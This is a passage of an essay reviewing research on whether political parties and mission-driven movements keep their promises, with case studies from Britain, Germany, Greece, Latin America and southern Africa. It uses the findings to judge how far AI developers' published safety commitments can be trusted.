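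Distrust doesn't explain the whole gap, however. Naurin's 2009 thesis, *Promising Democracy. Parties, Citizens and Election Promises*, found that the belief that parties break their promises isn't just another expression of general distrust in politicians. *Citizens' Definitions of Fulfilled Election Promises* (Naurin 2011), which drew on interviews with citizens, found that they also define kept and broken promises differently from scholars. Scholars look at written manifestos, but citizens also count what individual politicians say elsewhere, and even things nobody said but that they think politicians ought to have promised. Scholars mostly check whether the government acted, while citizens ask whether their own lives got better. Some people rely on a familiar story about promise-breaking politicians without comparing words and deeds at all. Politicians help spread that story. In Swedish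 televised debates, Naurin notes, the most common insult was that other parties were untrustworthy and didn't honor their word.

Mueller adds two explanations. He gave ordinary people detailed instructions for coding the same manifesto sentences as the experts, and found that the experts defined a pledge much more narrowly. He also classified more than 480,000 statements about promises in newspapers from Australia, Canada, Ireland and the United Kingdom, and found that the papers reported broken promises more often than fulfilled ones. A reader who relied only on the news would therefore underestimate how many promises politicians keep.

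Similar disagreements are likely over AI developers. Someone who distrusts a company will probably see breaches where an admirer sees compliance, and missed deadlines are more newsworthy than published reports. Still, the narrow definition isn't necessarily right for a company that says it exists to benefit humanity. Such a company has invited people to judge it by what happens to them, and citizens who do so may understand the promise better than a scholar who excludes that promise because she can't code it.

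### Is a revised promise a broken one?

Before the 2022 election, Australia's Labor Party promised to keep tax cuts that the previous government had legislated, including one due in July 2024 that mainly benefited higher earners. In January 2024, during a cost-of-living crisis, the Labor government announced that higher earners would get only about half of their cut and that people on lower and middle incomes would get the rest. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, defended the change by saying that nobody had anticipated the lasting effects of the pandemic and the war in Ukraine, and that when economic circumstances change, "it is a responsible thing to do to change our policy".

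Schneider and Thomson treat this as a classic broken promise, even though the government announced the change six months before the tax cut was due. They hold a party to what it said before the election. By that standard, the developer in the example above broke the promise it withdrew and scores 67%.

There is a good case for judging AI developers more leniently. They make promises about systems nobody has built yet, so a threshold that looked sensible when written may turn out to measure the wrong danger. Keeping to it could then take effort away from work that would make people safer. If observers call every revision a breach, developers will learn to promise less or to write commitments too vague to score. An announced change at least lets critics argue with the reasons, which they can't do if a company quietly ignores its policy. If a policy says from the start that the company will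 update it, readers have no right to expect its terms to last forever.

But a promise that its maker can rewrite binds very little. Ordinarily, the person who received a promise can release the one who made it, but the maker can't release himself. In the rule V + C > G, a developer that can revise its promise and face only some bad press has a small C, so its restraint depends almost entirely on how much it values the mission. Employees who accepted lower pay because of the old version don't get the money back. Schneider and Thomson also point out that parties sometimes knowingly make promises they may be unable to keep, because clear and ambitious promises win votes. A developer could do the same to attract recruits, and it would be more tempted to if it expected to revise the promise easily later.

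Public reactions don't settle the dispute. Schneider and Thomson describe experiments in which politicians' excuses for breaking promises improved people's opinions of them only slightly. But the dissertation *Pledge-based accountability* concludes that most voters think it important that politicians keep their promises, yet care even more that decisions match their own preferences. So whether people forgive a revision or call it a betrayal may well depend on whether they like the new policy.

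When a developer revises a promise, it helps to look at when it made the change, whether the change loosened the promise, and why. A developer has updated its promise honestly if it publishes evidence that its threshold measures the wrong danger and adopts an equally strict replacement long before any model comes near either threshold. But if it drops the threshold weeks before a new model would cross it, because of competition it could have foreseen when it made the promise, it has in effect broken the promise. Many real revisions will be harder to classify, because a developer can have both new evidence and a product waiting to be released. To make its reasons more believable, a developer could let independent trustees veto any loosening, or delay changes for six months before they take effect.

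However scorers label a revised commitment, they should keep its original wording and the date of every change, because companies can replace the old text on their websites. If a developer has loosened its promises each time they were about to become expensive, that is a good reason to expect it to do so again, even if it never technically broke one.

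## Do parties keep their promises once they govern?

Governing parties mostly keep their promises, at least in the dozen democracies where researchers have checked on a large scale. Thomson and colleagues studied more than 20,000 pledges and found that parties that took office at least partly fulfilled a clear majority of their pledges, and in some cases well over 80%. Schneider and Thomson put the average for governing parties at 61%. *Party Mandates and Democracy* (Royed, Naurin and Thomson, 2019), a book from the same project, reaches the same conclusion for most countries most of the time.

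Someone who knew only a party's manifesto would therefore have predicted its conduct fairly well. But governments varied widely around the average, and nobody with money or power was trying to block most of the promises it covers.

### What sharing power does to a promise

Thomson and colleagues found that governing parties kept the highest share of their promises in Canada, Portugal, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom, where one party often governs alone. Parties kept a lower share in Austria, Bulgaria, Germany, Ireland, Italy and the Netherlands, where coalitions are normal. American presidents' parties fell in between, probably because a president has to bargain with Congress.

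| Governing parties | How they governed | Pledges at least partly fulfilled |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Alone, with a majority | 86% |
| Sweden, 1994–2006 | Alone, without a majority | 87% |
| Sweden, 2006–2010 | In a majority coalition | 68% |
| United States | President's party | Over 60% |
| Netherlands | In coalitions | 57% |

The Swedish figures come from an earlier draft by Thomson and colleagues, which covered 18,743 pledges and 54 campaigns. Each figure is based on fewer than 140 pledges. The figures are useful because they compare governments within one country, but the coalition consisted of different parties and governed through the financial crisis, so sharing power may not explain the whole gap.

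The same draft also gives estimates that allow for other differences between governments, such as how long they lasted and how fast the economy grew. It reports them as odds, the chance that a party keeps a pledge divided by the chance that it doesn't. A party in a majority coalition had about a third the odds of a party governing alone with a majority. So if the party governing alone had an 80% chance of keeping a pledge (odds of 4 to 1), the coalition party would have about a 58% chance.

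Within a coalition, holding the post of prime minister raised a party's odds of keeping a pledge by 85% in the main analysis and by 59% in an analysis of coalitions alone. The odds nearly doubled if another party in the coalition had made the same pledge or a similar one. A junior party with an even chance of keeping a pledge that it alone had made would have about a 66% chance if a partner had made it too. Running the relevant ministry made no clear difference, presumably because ministers are bound by what the coalition has agreed.

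Parties governing alone kept their promises about as often without a majority in parliament as with one. Canada's Liberals at least partly fulfilled 72% of their pledges in the minority government they formed in 2004, although it lasted just over a year. A party governing alone without a majority was usually the largest party and often near the political centre, so its opponents may have found it hard to unite against it. Coalition partners seem to hinder a party's promises more than opposition parties do.

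It is less certain that coalitions themselves are to blame. When the researchers compared governments only within the same country and accounted for which party had the prime minister, the difference in promise-keeping between coalitions and single-party governments was no longer statistically significant. They suggest that too few countries may have tried both kinds of government for a difference to show, or that the advantage of governing alone may come from always having the prime minister.

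A forecaster should ask who else has to agree before an organisation can do what it promised. An AI developer that relies on a few investors and suppliers may be more like a junior coalition partner than a British majority government. The comparison is loose because a supplier has no vote in the company's decisions, though the supplier can make some of them very expensive.

### What the percentages leave out

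Parties choose what to promise. If they promised only what they were confident of delivering, a high rate of kept promises would show that they wrote their manifestos carefully, not that they stood firm in office.

Thomson and colleagues doubt that parties tailor their promises to what they can achieve. If they did, parties expecting to share power or face a weak economy would promise less and keep the same share of their promises as other parties, but the shares differ. The Republican Party regularly promised a constitutional amendment banning abortion, though it had little prospect of winning the majorities it would need. Such a promise can please loyal supporters or give a party something to trade away in negotiations. Small parties also tend to set out what they would do if they governed alone.

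This is good evidence that parties don't leave out every promise they expect to break, but they may leave out some. Nobody can count the promises a party considered and dropped for that reason. An AI developer's lawyers probably remove more from a draft than a party's activists do, since activists want ambitious promises and lawyers worry about lawsuits.

The percentages also give every pledge equal weight, as do the scores for the ten invented commitments. Ronald Reagan's Republicans at least partly kept promises to cut certain taxes and tighten eligibility for food stamps, but not promises to introduce a lower minimum wage for young people or tax credits for private school fees. Each of these counts once, as does any minor but testable administrative promise.

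Finally, a promise may be fulfilled for reasons unrelated to the party that made it. In Germany, 45% of the *opposition* parties' pledges were at least partly fulfilled, even though those parties had no ministers. Some of these pledges matched the government's own, some were things any government would have done, and governments sometimes adopt popular ideas from their opponents. So some of any governing party's pledges would probably have been fulfilled under its rivals too. The difference between governing and opposition parties' fulfillment rates is a better measure of the combined effect of making a promise and having the power to carry it out, though it doesn't separate the effect of the promise from the effect of what the party wanted anyway.

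### Presidents who hid their plans

We learn more about people who make promises when someone powerful wants those promises broken. In the 1980s and 1990s, many Latin American governments moved from state-run economies to market ones. They cut tariffs, sold state companies and dismissed public employees, often after saying something quite different in their campaigns.

In *Mandates and Democracy*, her 2001 book on these reversals, the political scientist Susan Stokes compared presidents' campaign messages with their early economic policies from 1982 to 1996. Carlos Menem of Argentina hinted that he would suspend payments on the foreign debt, but once in office he chose a former opponent who favored full repayment as his chief debt negotiator. Alberto Fujimori of Peru campaigned against sudden price rises, then imposed the largest price adjustment in recent memory ten days after taking office.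 Carlos Andrés Pérez of Venezuela promised a general wage increase, then reassured business leaders that there wouldn't be one. Stokes writes that these are three of a dozen examples she could have given.

Most presidents did not behave like this. *Elections and Economic Policy in Latin America*, a chapter of the book (Stokes, 2001), sorts them into four groups. Some campaigned for market reforms and carried them out. Others campaigned for jobs and state protection and delivered those policies. A third group said so little that even attentive voters couldn't have guessed what was coming. The fourth, "a sizable minority", campaigned for protection and then adopted market reforms.

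Most of the broken promises shifted policy towards what creditors and investors wanted, as we would expect if financial pressure caused them. But a debt crisis that hit the whole region would have pushed presidents the same way even if no creditor had lobbied them, so we can't tell from this pattern how much of the change was due to lobbying and how much to governments being short of money.

Some of these presidents also appear to have hidden their intentions during the campaign because they feared losing. Equality by Lot (2014), a blog that published excerpts from another chapter of the book, quotes Stokes as finding evidence of this in the campaigns themselves and in statistical comparisons. These candidates' promises were poor predictors of their policies from the day they made them, so no later change in pressure is needed to explain why they broke them.

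This is a puzzle for the economist Anthony Downs's well-known theory of why promises should be reliable. He argues that voters prefer a party whose behavior they can predict. A party that has been in opposition for years has no recent record for them to judge, so it needs them to trust its promises, and it can earn that trust only by keeping them when it wins. Courts do not enforce campaign promises. Stokes describes an English mother who sued Tony Blair's government over a campaign promise to protect scholarships like her daughter's. The judge criticised the government's conduct but held that, in law, "pre-election pledges are irrelevant".

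Downs's argument works only if a party cares enough about its future reputation. A candidate who expects to lose if he tells the truth may decide to mislead voters and repair his reputation after he wins, and he may succeed. Voters in Argentina and Peru let presidents who had misled them change the constitution to run again, and then re-elected them. But in Venezuela and the Dominican Republic, voters punished the party of the president who had misled them.

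Stokes asked whether the presidents who switched policies were serving voters or themselves. Hiding the plan isn't enough to tell, because both kinds of politician would hide an unpopular plan in order to win. She therefore asked whether they switched because they believed market policies were best for voters or because they found those policies useful to themselves, whatever happened to voters. The test is sensible but hard to apply, because a self-serving president would also claim to have acted for the country. Re-election doesn't settle the question either. It shows that many voters could live with the results, but a selfish president can benefit from good results too.

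Stokes argues that a government devoted to its people's welfare may sometimes mislead them in a campaign and then adopt policies they dislike. She still thinks this does harm, because people who have been misled can't choose well. Voters also find it hard to hold governments to account, so bad governments will be tempted to do the same. But her argument does mean that a broken promise doesn't prove bad motives. For forecasting, it matters more that good motives don't guarantee a promise will be kept. Peruvians who trusted Fujimori's campaign would have been wrong about prices, whatever his reasons for changing policy.

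### Promises that markets dislike

Latin America in those years was an extreme case, with new democracies deep in debt. Christina Schneider and Robert Thomson looked for a milder version of the same pressure in the 12 countries of the pledge project. They concluded in the *American Journal of Political Science* (2024) that integration into the world economy makes governing parties much less likely to keep their promises.

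In the conference version of *Globalization and Promissory Representation*, Schneider and Thomson analysed 7,770 pledges by parties that went on to govern. They measured globalisation with an index that combines actual trade and investment with the rules that allow them. Scores ranged from 40 to 91, with the United States in the 1970s and 1980s among the less globalised cases and Ireland around 2000 among the most. An increase of one standard deviation, about 12 points, was associated with 39% lower odds that a party kept a pledge. With everything else at its average, a party had a 68% chance of keeping a pledge in a country one standard deviation below the mean and a 48% chance in a country one standard deviation above it.

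Economic globalisation may make it harder for parties to keep their promises, for three reasons. World markets bring shocks that parties didn't foresee when they wrote their manifestos. Treaties rule out some policies. Companies that depend on trade and investors who can move their money elsewhere lobby against promises that would hurt them. The French Socialists, for example, won the 1981 election on a programme of nationalisation and redistribution, then turned to policies that international financiers preferred.

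The evidence is better for lobbying and treaties than for shocks. Trade and investment rules predicted broken promises, and so did actual flows of goods and money, which are the closest available measure of business power. A measure of economic uncertainty did not predict them, but it only counted how often country reports used words like "uncertain", so it may have been too crude to detect an effect.

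If business pressure is part of the explanation, globalisation should have less effect on promises that business likes, and it did. The effect was weaker for parties further to the right, whose policies tend to suit investors. It was not statistically significant for the most right-wing parties in the sample, including Margaret Thatcher's Conservatives in 1983 and 1987 and the Republicans in 1984 and 1988. It was stronger for centre-left parties, which more often promise regulation and public spending. In the six countries where the researchers could sort pledges by type, globalisation had no detectable effect on promises to cut taxes or programmes, but it made parties less likely to keep promises to expand programmes or raise taxes.

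This is probably the most useful result here for judging AI developers. It supports giving extra weight to promises that investors want the developer to drop.

The size of the effect calls for caution, partly because the 7,770 pledges are not independent tests, since those in the same manifesto all face the same economy. In their 2026 book, Schneider and Thomson therefore repeated the analysis with the manifesto as the unit. With 81 cases, the estimate hardly changed, at 38% lower odds. On this stricter test, however, only actual flows of trade and money had a statistically significant effect, while the rules did not. They also found no clear decline in promise-keeping over the decades, although globalisation rose for most of that time. They argue that a simple trend can mislead because many other things affect whether a party keeps its promises. That is reasonable, but it means the result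 depends more heavily on whether they accounted for those other things correctly.

Parties don't seem to respond to the pressure by promising less. Schneider and Thomson compared 160 manifestos and found no link between a country's exposure to world markets and the number of pledges its parties made. In more exposed countries, parties devoted a slightly larger share of their pledges to expanding programmes, the kind they were more likely to break there. Voters who feel exposed to world markets may want more protection from their governments, and parties offer it to win their votes. Ntounias, Schneider and Thomson point out in *Campaign Promises, Political Ambiguity, and Globalization* that this puts parties in a difficult position, because voters also punish them for breaking promises. Parties can try to avoid this problem by making their promises vague.

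Right-wing parties have also failed to keep promises. In January 2010 David Cameron, Britain's opposition leader, promised to cut net migration to the "tens of thousands" a year, and the Conservative manifesto adopted the pledge. People who helped write it told Schneider and Thomson that the party's leaders sincerely believed they could do it. In office, the government capped skilled migration from outside the European Union, set a minimum income for people bringing in foreign spouses and cracked down on bogus colleges. Net migration fell somewhat, then rose again after 2012, and never came close to the target. In *Globalization and Promissory Representation*, a summary for the journal's website, Schneider and Thomson (2023) blame economic uncertainty, international law and powerful business interests. EU citizens, for instance, had a legal right to move to Britain. Cameron had promised an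 outcome that depended on the decisions of people he didn't control.

### The Liberal Democrats and tuition fees

The Liberal Democrats, Cameron's coalition partners, broke a promise that was entirely within their control. Before the 2010 election, Britain's National Union of Students asked candidates to sign a pledge to "vote against any increase in fees in the next parliament". More than 1,000 candidates signed, including all 57 Liberal Democrats who won seats.

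The first half of the commitment left almost no room for interpretation. It specified an action and a period, it bound each signatory personally, and anyone could check it against the voting record. The second half, a promise to press the government for a fairer alternative, was vaguer.

No party won a majority. The Conservatives, with 306 seats, formed a coalition with the Liberal Democrats, who entered national government for the first time. The coalition agreement said that the government would wait for a review of university funding, and that Liberal Democrat MPs could abstain if they couldn't accept its response. Abstaining would have broken the pledge, since they had promised to vote against. The party had therefore negotiated permission to break its promise several months before its MPs had to decide how to vote.

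The review came out in October 2010, and the government proposed letting universities charge up to £9,000 a year. Students protested in London. On 9 December the House of Commons approved the increase, with 27 Liberal Democrats voting for it, 21 voting against and eight abstaining.

Vince Cable, the Liberal Democrat minister responsible for universities, argued that the pledge wasn't binding because the party hadn't won the election outright and so couldn't carry out its whole manifesto. This is a fair defence of a promise to abolish fees, which would need a majority, but a much weaker one for a promise about how an MP will vote. Each of the party's 57 MPs could have voted against the increase, as 21 of them did, but keeping the pledge carried some risk to their place in the coalition, or at least to their influence in it.

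Nick Clegg, the party's leader, attributed the change to the state of the public finances and the compromises of coalition. He also argued that the new system was progressive, because graduates would repay their loans only once they earned more than £21,000 and the lowest earners would pay less than before. If he was right, some students were better off under the new policy, but students had asked him to vote against it and he had promised to do so.

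The risk that the pledge would be broken was clearer from the circumstances than from its wording. The Liberal Democrats were the junior partner and new to government, the economy was weak, and only 13 Conservative candidates had signed the pledge. If a party already in power and governing alone with a majority has an 80% chance of keeping a typical pledge, Thomson and colleagues' draft estimates imply a chance of about 31% for a junior coalition partner with no experience of government, before allowing for the economy or the lack of Conservative support. These estimates are averages over thousands of pledges, many of them less prominent than this one, so the figure is only a rough guide. The pledge was broken even though Cable ran the relevant ministry, which fits the finding that controlling the ministry makes little difference. The coalition did scrap identity cards, which both parties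 had promised to do.

The signature also didn't help predict which Liberal Democrats would hold out, because all of them had signed. Their roles may have been a better guide. Clegg and Cable, who had a government to keep together, voted for the increase, while two former leaders, Charles Kennedy and Menzies Campbell, voted against it. For a company, one could similarly ask which signatories of a charter now have the most to lose by keeping to it.

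Breaking the pledge badly damaged the party. A Channel 4 News poll just after the vote put its support among students at 11%, down from 42% at the election, and 83% of students said they felt let down. So even a large penalty may not stop people from breaking a promise if it comes later than the reward or if they underestimate it. Clegg apologised in September 2012. He said that he shouldn't have signed the pledge, though not that he should have voted differently, and that he would make no more pledges unless his party was clear about how it could keep them.

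## What happens to movements with a mission when they take office?

The Liberal Democrats were a conventional party that broke one famous promise. AI developers that say they exist to benefit humanity have more in common with parties that grew out of movements, such as socialism, the green movement and the fight against white minority rule in southern Africa. People joined those movements for a purpose, often making sacrifices, so they were probably more sincere than most politicians. Many of these parties still changed a great deal after taking power, or even while preparing for it.

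### Why organisations end up serving their leaders

Robert Michels, a German-born sociologist, belonged to Germany's Social Democratic Party until 1907. In *Political Parties* (1911), he tried to explain why a few leaders come to control organisations founded on equality.

His argument, in the excerpts reprinted as *Oligarchy* (Michels, 1966), begins with the weakness of ordinary workers, who have to organise because they can't stand up to an employer alone. Thousands of members can't meet whenever something needs deciding, so they choose delegates. At first they control those delegates tightly. In the early Italian farm workers' leagues, a leader needed four-fifths of the votes to win election, and nobody could negotiate wages for the league until every member had signed a written authorisation. Some English unions picked their delegates by lot.

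As the organization grows, its work requires knowledge of law, finance and negotiation, and members chosen by lottery can no longer do it, so the members start to pay full-time officials. The German socialists opened a school for them in Berlin in 1906. Of its 141 students in 1910–11, 52 were experienced employees of the labor movement, 49 got jobs in it as soon as they finished, and 40 had to go back to manual work. Michels thought such schools widened the gap between leaders and members without anyone intending it.

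Members can still vote their leaders out, but have nobody ready to replace them. A leader who knows this can get his way by threatening to resign. In May 1906, 24 of the 27 socialists in Italy's Chamber of Deputies gave up their seats because they disagreed with the party's members about a general strike. All but three were re-elected and had more authority than before.

Finally, the leaders' aims change, which the encyclopedia entry *Michels, Robert* calls the displacement of goals. A party with a treasury, newspapers and hundreds of salaried staff could lose all of them in a failed uprising, so its officials begin to care more about the party's survival than about the revolution. Michels concluded that organization leads to oligarchy, or rule by a few.

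Michels was mostly describing people who sincerely believed in democracy but acted against it because of the demands of running a large organisation. If he was right, choosing sincere founders would not solve the problem.

The evidence supports a weaker claim than the law Michels proposed. By the encyclopedia entry's count, he used "oligarchy" for ten different things, from the existence of leaders to the loss of the original aims, and they don't always occur together. A party could have permanent professional leaders and still carry out its programme. Competition between parties also restrains leaders, because they need votes from people they don't control. May, in *Democracy, Organization, Michels*, suggested that Michels thought organisation and democracy were compatible. Michels was also not a neutral observer, since he disliked the compromises of electoral politics and later sympathised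 with fascism. Still, Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024) accepts that professional staff tend to dominate large parties, and that workers who become full-time politicians usually stop being working-class.

For AI developers, the change in aims matters more than the concentration of power. Companies don't promise their staff a vote, so concentrating power in a chief executive breaks no promise. But founders who started a company as a means to safe AI may come to treat the company's survival as the aim.

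### A union that stayed democratic

The American sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset thought Michels best explained why reform movements so often furthered the opposite of their aims once they had power. But looking back on his research, Lipset (1988) wrote that the political system of the International Typographical Union showed that Michels's iron law of oligarchy "was not made of iron". The union, which represented North American printers, was a large organisation in which two parties competed for the leadership.

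Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman studied the union in the early 1950s and published *Union Democracy* in 1956. They interviewed 434 ordinary members in New York, as well as shop chairmen and the leaders of both parties. They sampled print shops instead of individuals to compare men of similar backgrounds who worked in different surroundings. The differences were large and consistent, which suggests that a man's workplace affected his part in union politics, whatever his character.

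The book traces the union's democracy to several conditions. Local unions had formed the national one and kept enough independence to shelter an opposition. Printers had good wages and a respected trade, so an officer who lost an election could return to the print shop without losing much income or standing. Many worked at night and spent their free time with other printers, often in clubs where they could discuss the union and practise running an organisation without the leaders' help. Neither party was strong enough to get rid of the other.

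These conditions weaken particular steps in Michels's argument. Officers who would lose little by leaving office have less reason to cling to their posts, and members who run their own clubs have replacements ready. AcaWiki's *Union democracy* describes the book as a rebuttal of Michels. However, if Michels were right about nearly all other unions, we would still expect to find one democratic union with very unusual conditions. Democracy also did not protect the printers from outside threats. Computers took over much of their trade, and in 1987 the union merged into the Communications Workers of America.

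An outsider can ask similar questions about an AI developer. Would executives who left after losing an argument over safety be almost as well off? Can staff learn what the company is doing without relying on management? Skilled researchers can easily find other work, as the printers could, though many would still own shares in the company after they left.

### The Greens in coalition

The founders of Europe's Green parties shared Michels's worry about leaders and made rules to address it. Some parties had collective leaderships, and the German Greens wanted to keep party office separate from seats in parliament. *Green Parties in National Governments*, edited by Müller-Rommel and Poguntke, compares the Greens' first experiences of national government in Belgium, Finland, France, Germany and Italy. In it, Poguntke (2002) found that nearly all of these parties had to become more centralised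 after they took office, even though several had already centralised in preparation.

The German Greens reorganised their leadership twice soon after joining the federal government in 1998, and the Finnish Greens gave up their ban on the party's chairperson becoming a minister. Ministers gained power over ordinary members without anyone having to plan it, because they had to make decisions quickly and got most of the media's attention. According to the Green European Journal, some difficult decisions are made only after weeks of private negotiation, and members begin to wonder whether the party has betrayed its belief in internal democracy. But the German Greens and Belgium's French-speaking Greens kept their collective leaderships.

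The Greens did best on policies that threatened few economic interests. They won more rights for gay and lesbian couples and a more liberal approach to asylum seekers. They did much worse on nuclear power, even though most of their parties had grown out of opposition to it. The French Greens achieved almost nothing there. The German Greens had demanded an immediate end to nuclear generation in the early 1980s, but in government they accepted a phase-out over two or three decades, with no date for closing the last power station. This fits Schneider and Thomson's finding that promises unwelcome to business are harder to keep.

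The German Greens were also in a weak bargaining position. Threats to resign helped the Italian socialists because their voters had nobody to replace them with. But if the Greens had walked out, Gerhard Schröder, the Social Democratic chancellor, could have sought a majority with the Free Democrats or the Christian Democrats. The Greens had no other plausible partner, so leaving meant returning to opposition after 20 years of trying to get into government.

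The nuclear promise looks different now than it did when Poguntke was writing in 2002. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010, then reversed that decision after the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011. Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023, under a timetable that Merkel's conservatives had set. The Greens' demand for an immediate halt still counts as a broken promise, but Germany did achieve their larger aim of ending nuclear power. The Greens deserve some of the credit, though nobody can say how much.

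War divided the party more sharply. Many Greens came from the peace movement, and when they took office, their 1980 basic programme still called for dissolving NATO. Within months, their foreign minister, Joschka Fischer, was defending NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia over Kosovo. At a party conference in May 1999, a protester hit him with a bag of paint, but most delegates backed him. Fischer said that he had learned two lessons from German history, never again war and never again Auschwitz, and that the second now required force.

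His opponents thought he had abandoned the party's purpose, but he could fairly claim to be serving another part of it. When a mission contains two values that can conflict, an outsider can't tell from its wording which one the leaders will choose. An AI developer's promise to benefit humanity is even less specific, since the developer could use it to justify either releasing a medically useful model or delaying it because it is dangerous.

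In November 2001 Schröder made the vote on sending troops for the campaign in Afghanistan a vote of confidence in his government. Eight Green members of parliament had opposed the deployment, but keeping their promise now risked bringing down the government as well as defeating the deployment. Four voted for it and four against, which gave Schröder his majority and kept the coalition in office.

### Movements that won outright

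Movements that won power on their own help show whether coalition partners were the whole reason others strayed from their missions. Roger Southall's *Liberation Movements in Power* (2013) examines three of them: ZANU-PF, which has governed Zimbabwe since 1980, SWAPO in Namibia since 1990, and the African National Congress (ANC) in South Africa since 1994. Each had fought white minority rule in the name of freedom and equality, and came to dominate its country's elections.

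Southall argues that all three movements blurred the line between party and state. They put loyalists into public posts, and well-connected people used their access to the state to get rich. Their history also gave them a reason to hold on to power, because leaders who believe that their movement freed the nation can easily conclude that anyone who opposes it is the nation's enemy. This resembles the thinking of an AI developer that believes only its own victory will keep humanity safe.

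The three movements' records in office differed, though. ZANU-PF's supporters beat and killed opposition members before Zimbabwe's 2008 presidential run-off. The ANC presided over serious corruption, but it also built houses and paid cash grants to millions of poor people, and when it lost its majority in 2024 it formed a coalition. The movements had made similar promises, so those promises can't explain the difference. South Africa's stronger courts and press probably explain some of it, although the two countries differ in many other ways.

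These governments also still faced outside pressure. They inherited very unequal economies that depended on investors, and the settlements that brought them to power protected existing property. Some of their retreat from redistribution may therefore have come from weakness, as with the German Greens, rather than from too much power.

### When losing the mission is the hope

Scholars of radical parties often hope for the change that Michels regretted. They suggest that radical parties drop their most extreme aims when they take part in elections, because they need votes and allies. In *Can Islamists Become Moderates?* (2011), Jillian Schwedler reviewed the evidence, mainly on Islamist parties in the Middle East, and found it mixed.

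Researchers use "moderation" to mean different things. A party may give up violence and accept election results without its members changing their beliefs, and individual members may change while the party doesn't. And if moderate parties are the ones that choose to stand in elections, taking part may not have caused their moderation.

In earlier research, Schwedler compared Islamist parties in Jordan and Yemen. Both had taken part in elections, but only the Jordanian party became clearly more moderate. Its leaders had debated at length whether their religious principles permitted each step, such as cooperating with communists. The Yemeni party was a looser alliance that never had to settle such questions. A comparison of two parties can't prove much, but it suggests that taking part in elections is not enough to make a party more moderate and that debate within the party matters too.

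Whether a party has changed its beliefs or only its behavior matters for forecasting. A party that acts moderately because it needs allies may stop once it can win alone. Similarly, a developer that acts cautiously because customers or regulators insist on it may stop when they no longer do.

### Syriza and its creditors

Greece in 2015 was an unusually quick test of a mission under financial pressure. In September 2014, Alexis Tsipras, the leader of the left-wing party Syriza, announced a programme to end austerity. He promised to restore the minimum wage to €751 a month, provide free electricity and food aid to poor households, and negotiate a large write-off of the public debt. Syriza said it would carry out the domestic measures whatever happened in the negotiations, and it intended to keep Greece in the euro.

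Syriza won the January 2015 election with 149 of the 300 seats and governed with a small right-wing party. But the state depended on loans from other euro countries and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), and Greek banks depended on emergency funding from the European Central Bank. The lenders wanted further spending cuts and tax rises. In late June, Tsipras called a referendum on their terms. The central bank refused to increase the emergency funding, the government closed the banks and limited withdrawals to €60 a day, and Greece missed a payment to the IMF.

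On 5 July, 61% of voters rejected the terms. Eight days later Tsipras agreed to a new programme of up to €86 billion in loans, on conditions many observers thought were harsher. His government had passed its law on food and electricity for the poor, but it had not ended austerity. Many of his own members of parliament rebelled. He called another election for September and won again.

Tsipras said he had no real choice, because refusing the creditors' terms would have led to a banking collapse and an exit from the euro that voters had not asked for. Polls showed that most Greeks wanted to keep the euro, and the danger of losing it was serious, since Germany's finance ministry had proposed that Greece leave it temporarily. Yanis Varoufakis, who resigned as finance minister the day after the referendum, argued that Greece could have held out by setting up its own payment system and refusing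 to repay bonds held by the European Central Bank. He thought the creditors would then have offered better terms.

We can't know who was right in July 2015, but having few options then doesn't excuse the promise Tsipras had made the previous September. Syriza could end austerity and stay in the euro only if its creditors agreed, and they had given little sign that they would. Either Tsipras misjudged them or he promised voters something he knew he might not be able to deliver.

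In January 2015, anyone forecasting what Syriza would do in office could see whose consent it needed and roughly when Greece's money would run out. Both suggested that it would retreat. How sincerely Syriza opposed austerity was much less informative.

### When words do predict conduct

There is good evidence that what politicians say before an election can predict how they treat democracy afterwards. Medzihorsky and Lindberg (2024), in *Walking the Talk*, tested political scientist Juan Linz's idea that politicians who will undermine democracy tend to reveal it beforehand.

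The researchers used ratings from 665 experts, covering parties that won more than 5% of the vote in elections in 169 countries between 1970 and 2019. The experts judged whether, before the election, each party's leaders were committed to free elections and civil liberties, demonised their opponents, discouraged political violence and respected minority rights. The researchers combined the answers into an index from 0 to 1, giving the most weight to commitment to free elections and civil liberties and the least to demonising opponents. A party scoring above 0.43 counts as "anti-pluralist".

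They then looked at 771 cases in which a party won or kept the leadership of a democratic government and checked whether democracy there was declining substantially a year later.

| Party that won | Cases | Democracy in decline a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-pluralist | 193 | 56 (29%) |
| Pluralist | 578 | 36 (6%) |
| All | 771 | 92 (12%) |

Someone who knew nothing about a winning party should therefore have put the risk at 12%. That estimate should have risen to 29% if they learned the party was anti-pluralist and fallen to 6% if they learned it wasn't. If we pick one government at random from the declining cases and one from the rest, the index alone gives the declining one the higher risk 79% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and a similar measure of populism is right 66% of the time. Adding facts about each country, such as its wealth and the strength of its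 courts, raises that 79% only to 83%.

These are impressive results for a measure of what party leaders say, but 71% of anti-pluralist victories were not followed by decline within a year. Silvio Berlusconi's party scored 0.72 before it won in Italy in 2001, and Italian institutions remained largely intact. Syriza scored 0.53 in 2015, mostly for its attacks on opponents and its attitude to political violence, and it left office peacefully after losing the 2019 election. By contrast, Bulgaria's GERB scored only 0.13 when it won in 2009, but the country's democracy then weakened substantially.

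The index might do less well as a real forecast, for two reasons. The experts rated many elections years afterwards, so what a party did later may have influenced how they remembered what it had said. Many of the winners were already in office, so the experts could judge them partly by their conduct in government. Medzihorsky and Lindberg repeated the analysis using only newly elected parties and report broadly similar estimates, which helps with the second problem but not the first.

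The index also gave little early warning in some of the best-known cases, where parties' recent statements were a better guide than their founding ones. Turkey's Justice and Development Party, which promised in 2002 to strengthen the courts and press freedom, started out with a pluralist score, as did the governing parties that later weakened democracy in Hungary and Poland. Poland's Law and Justice party scored 0.23 when it first gained power in 2005 and 0.71 when it returned in 2015, after which the country's democracy declined sharply.

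The researchers chose not to rely on manifestos. In 2017 the manifesto of Germany's far-right AfD mentioned democracy favorably much more often than that of Merkel's Christian Democrats. Praising democracy carries little risk for a party, but openly calling opponents traitors or excusing violence can lose it moderate voters. For AI developers, this suggests paying less attention to charters that praise safety than to occasions when executives mock it, attack critics or say that rules shouldn't apply to them. What executives say in interviews and to their staff may reveal more than statements that lawyers have checked.

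### Where the comparison with companies fails

The percentages for parties can't be applied to companies, because Medzihorsky and Lindberg had 771 cases and a common measure of the outcome, and neither exists for AI developers. It is safer to check whether the same mechanisms are present in a given company, such as a leader nobody can replace or a partner with too much to lose by leaving.

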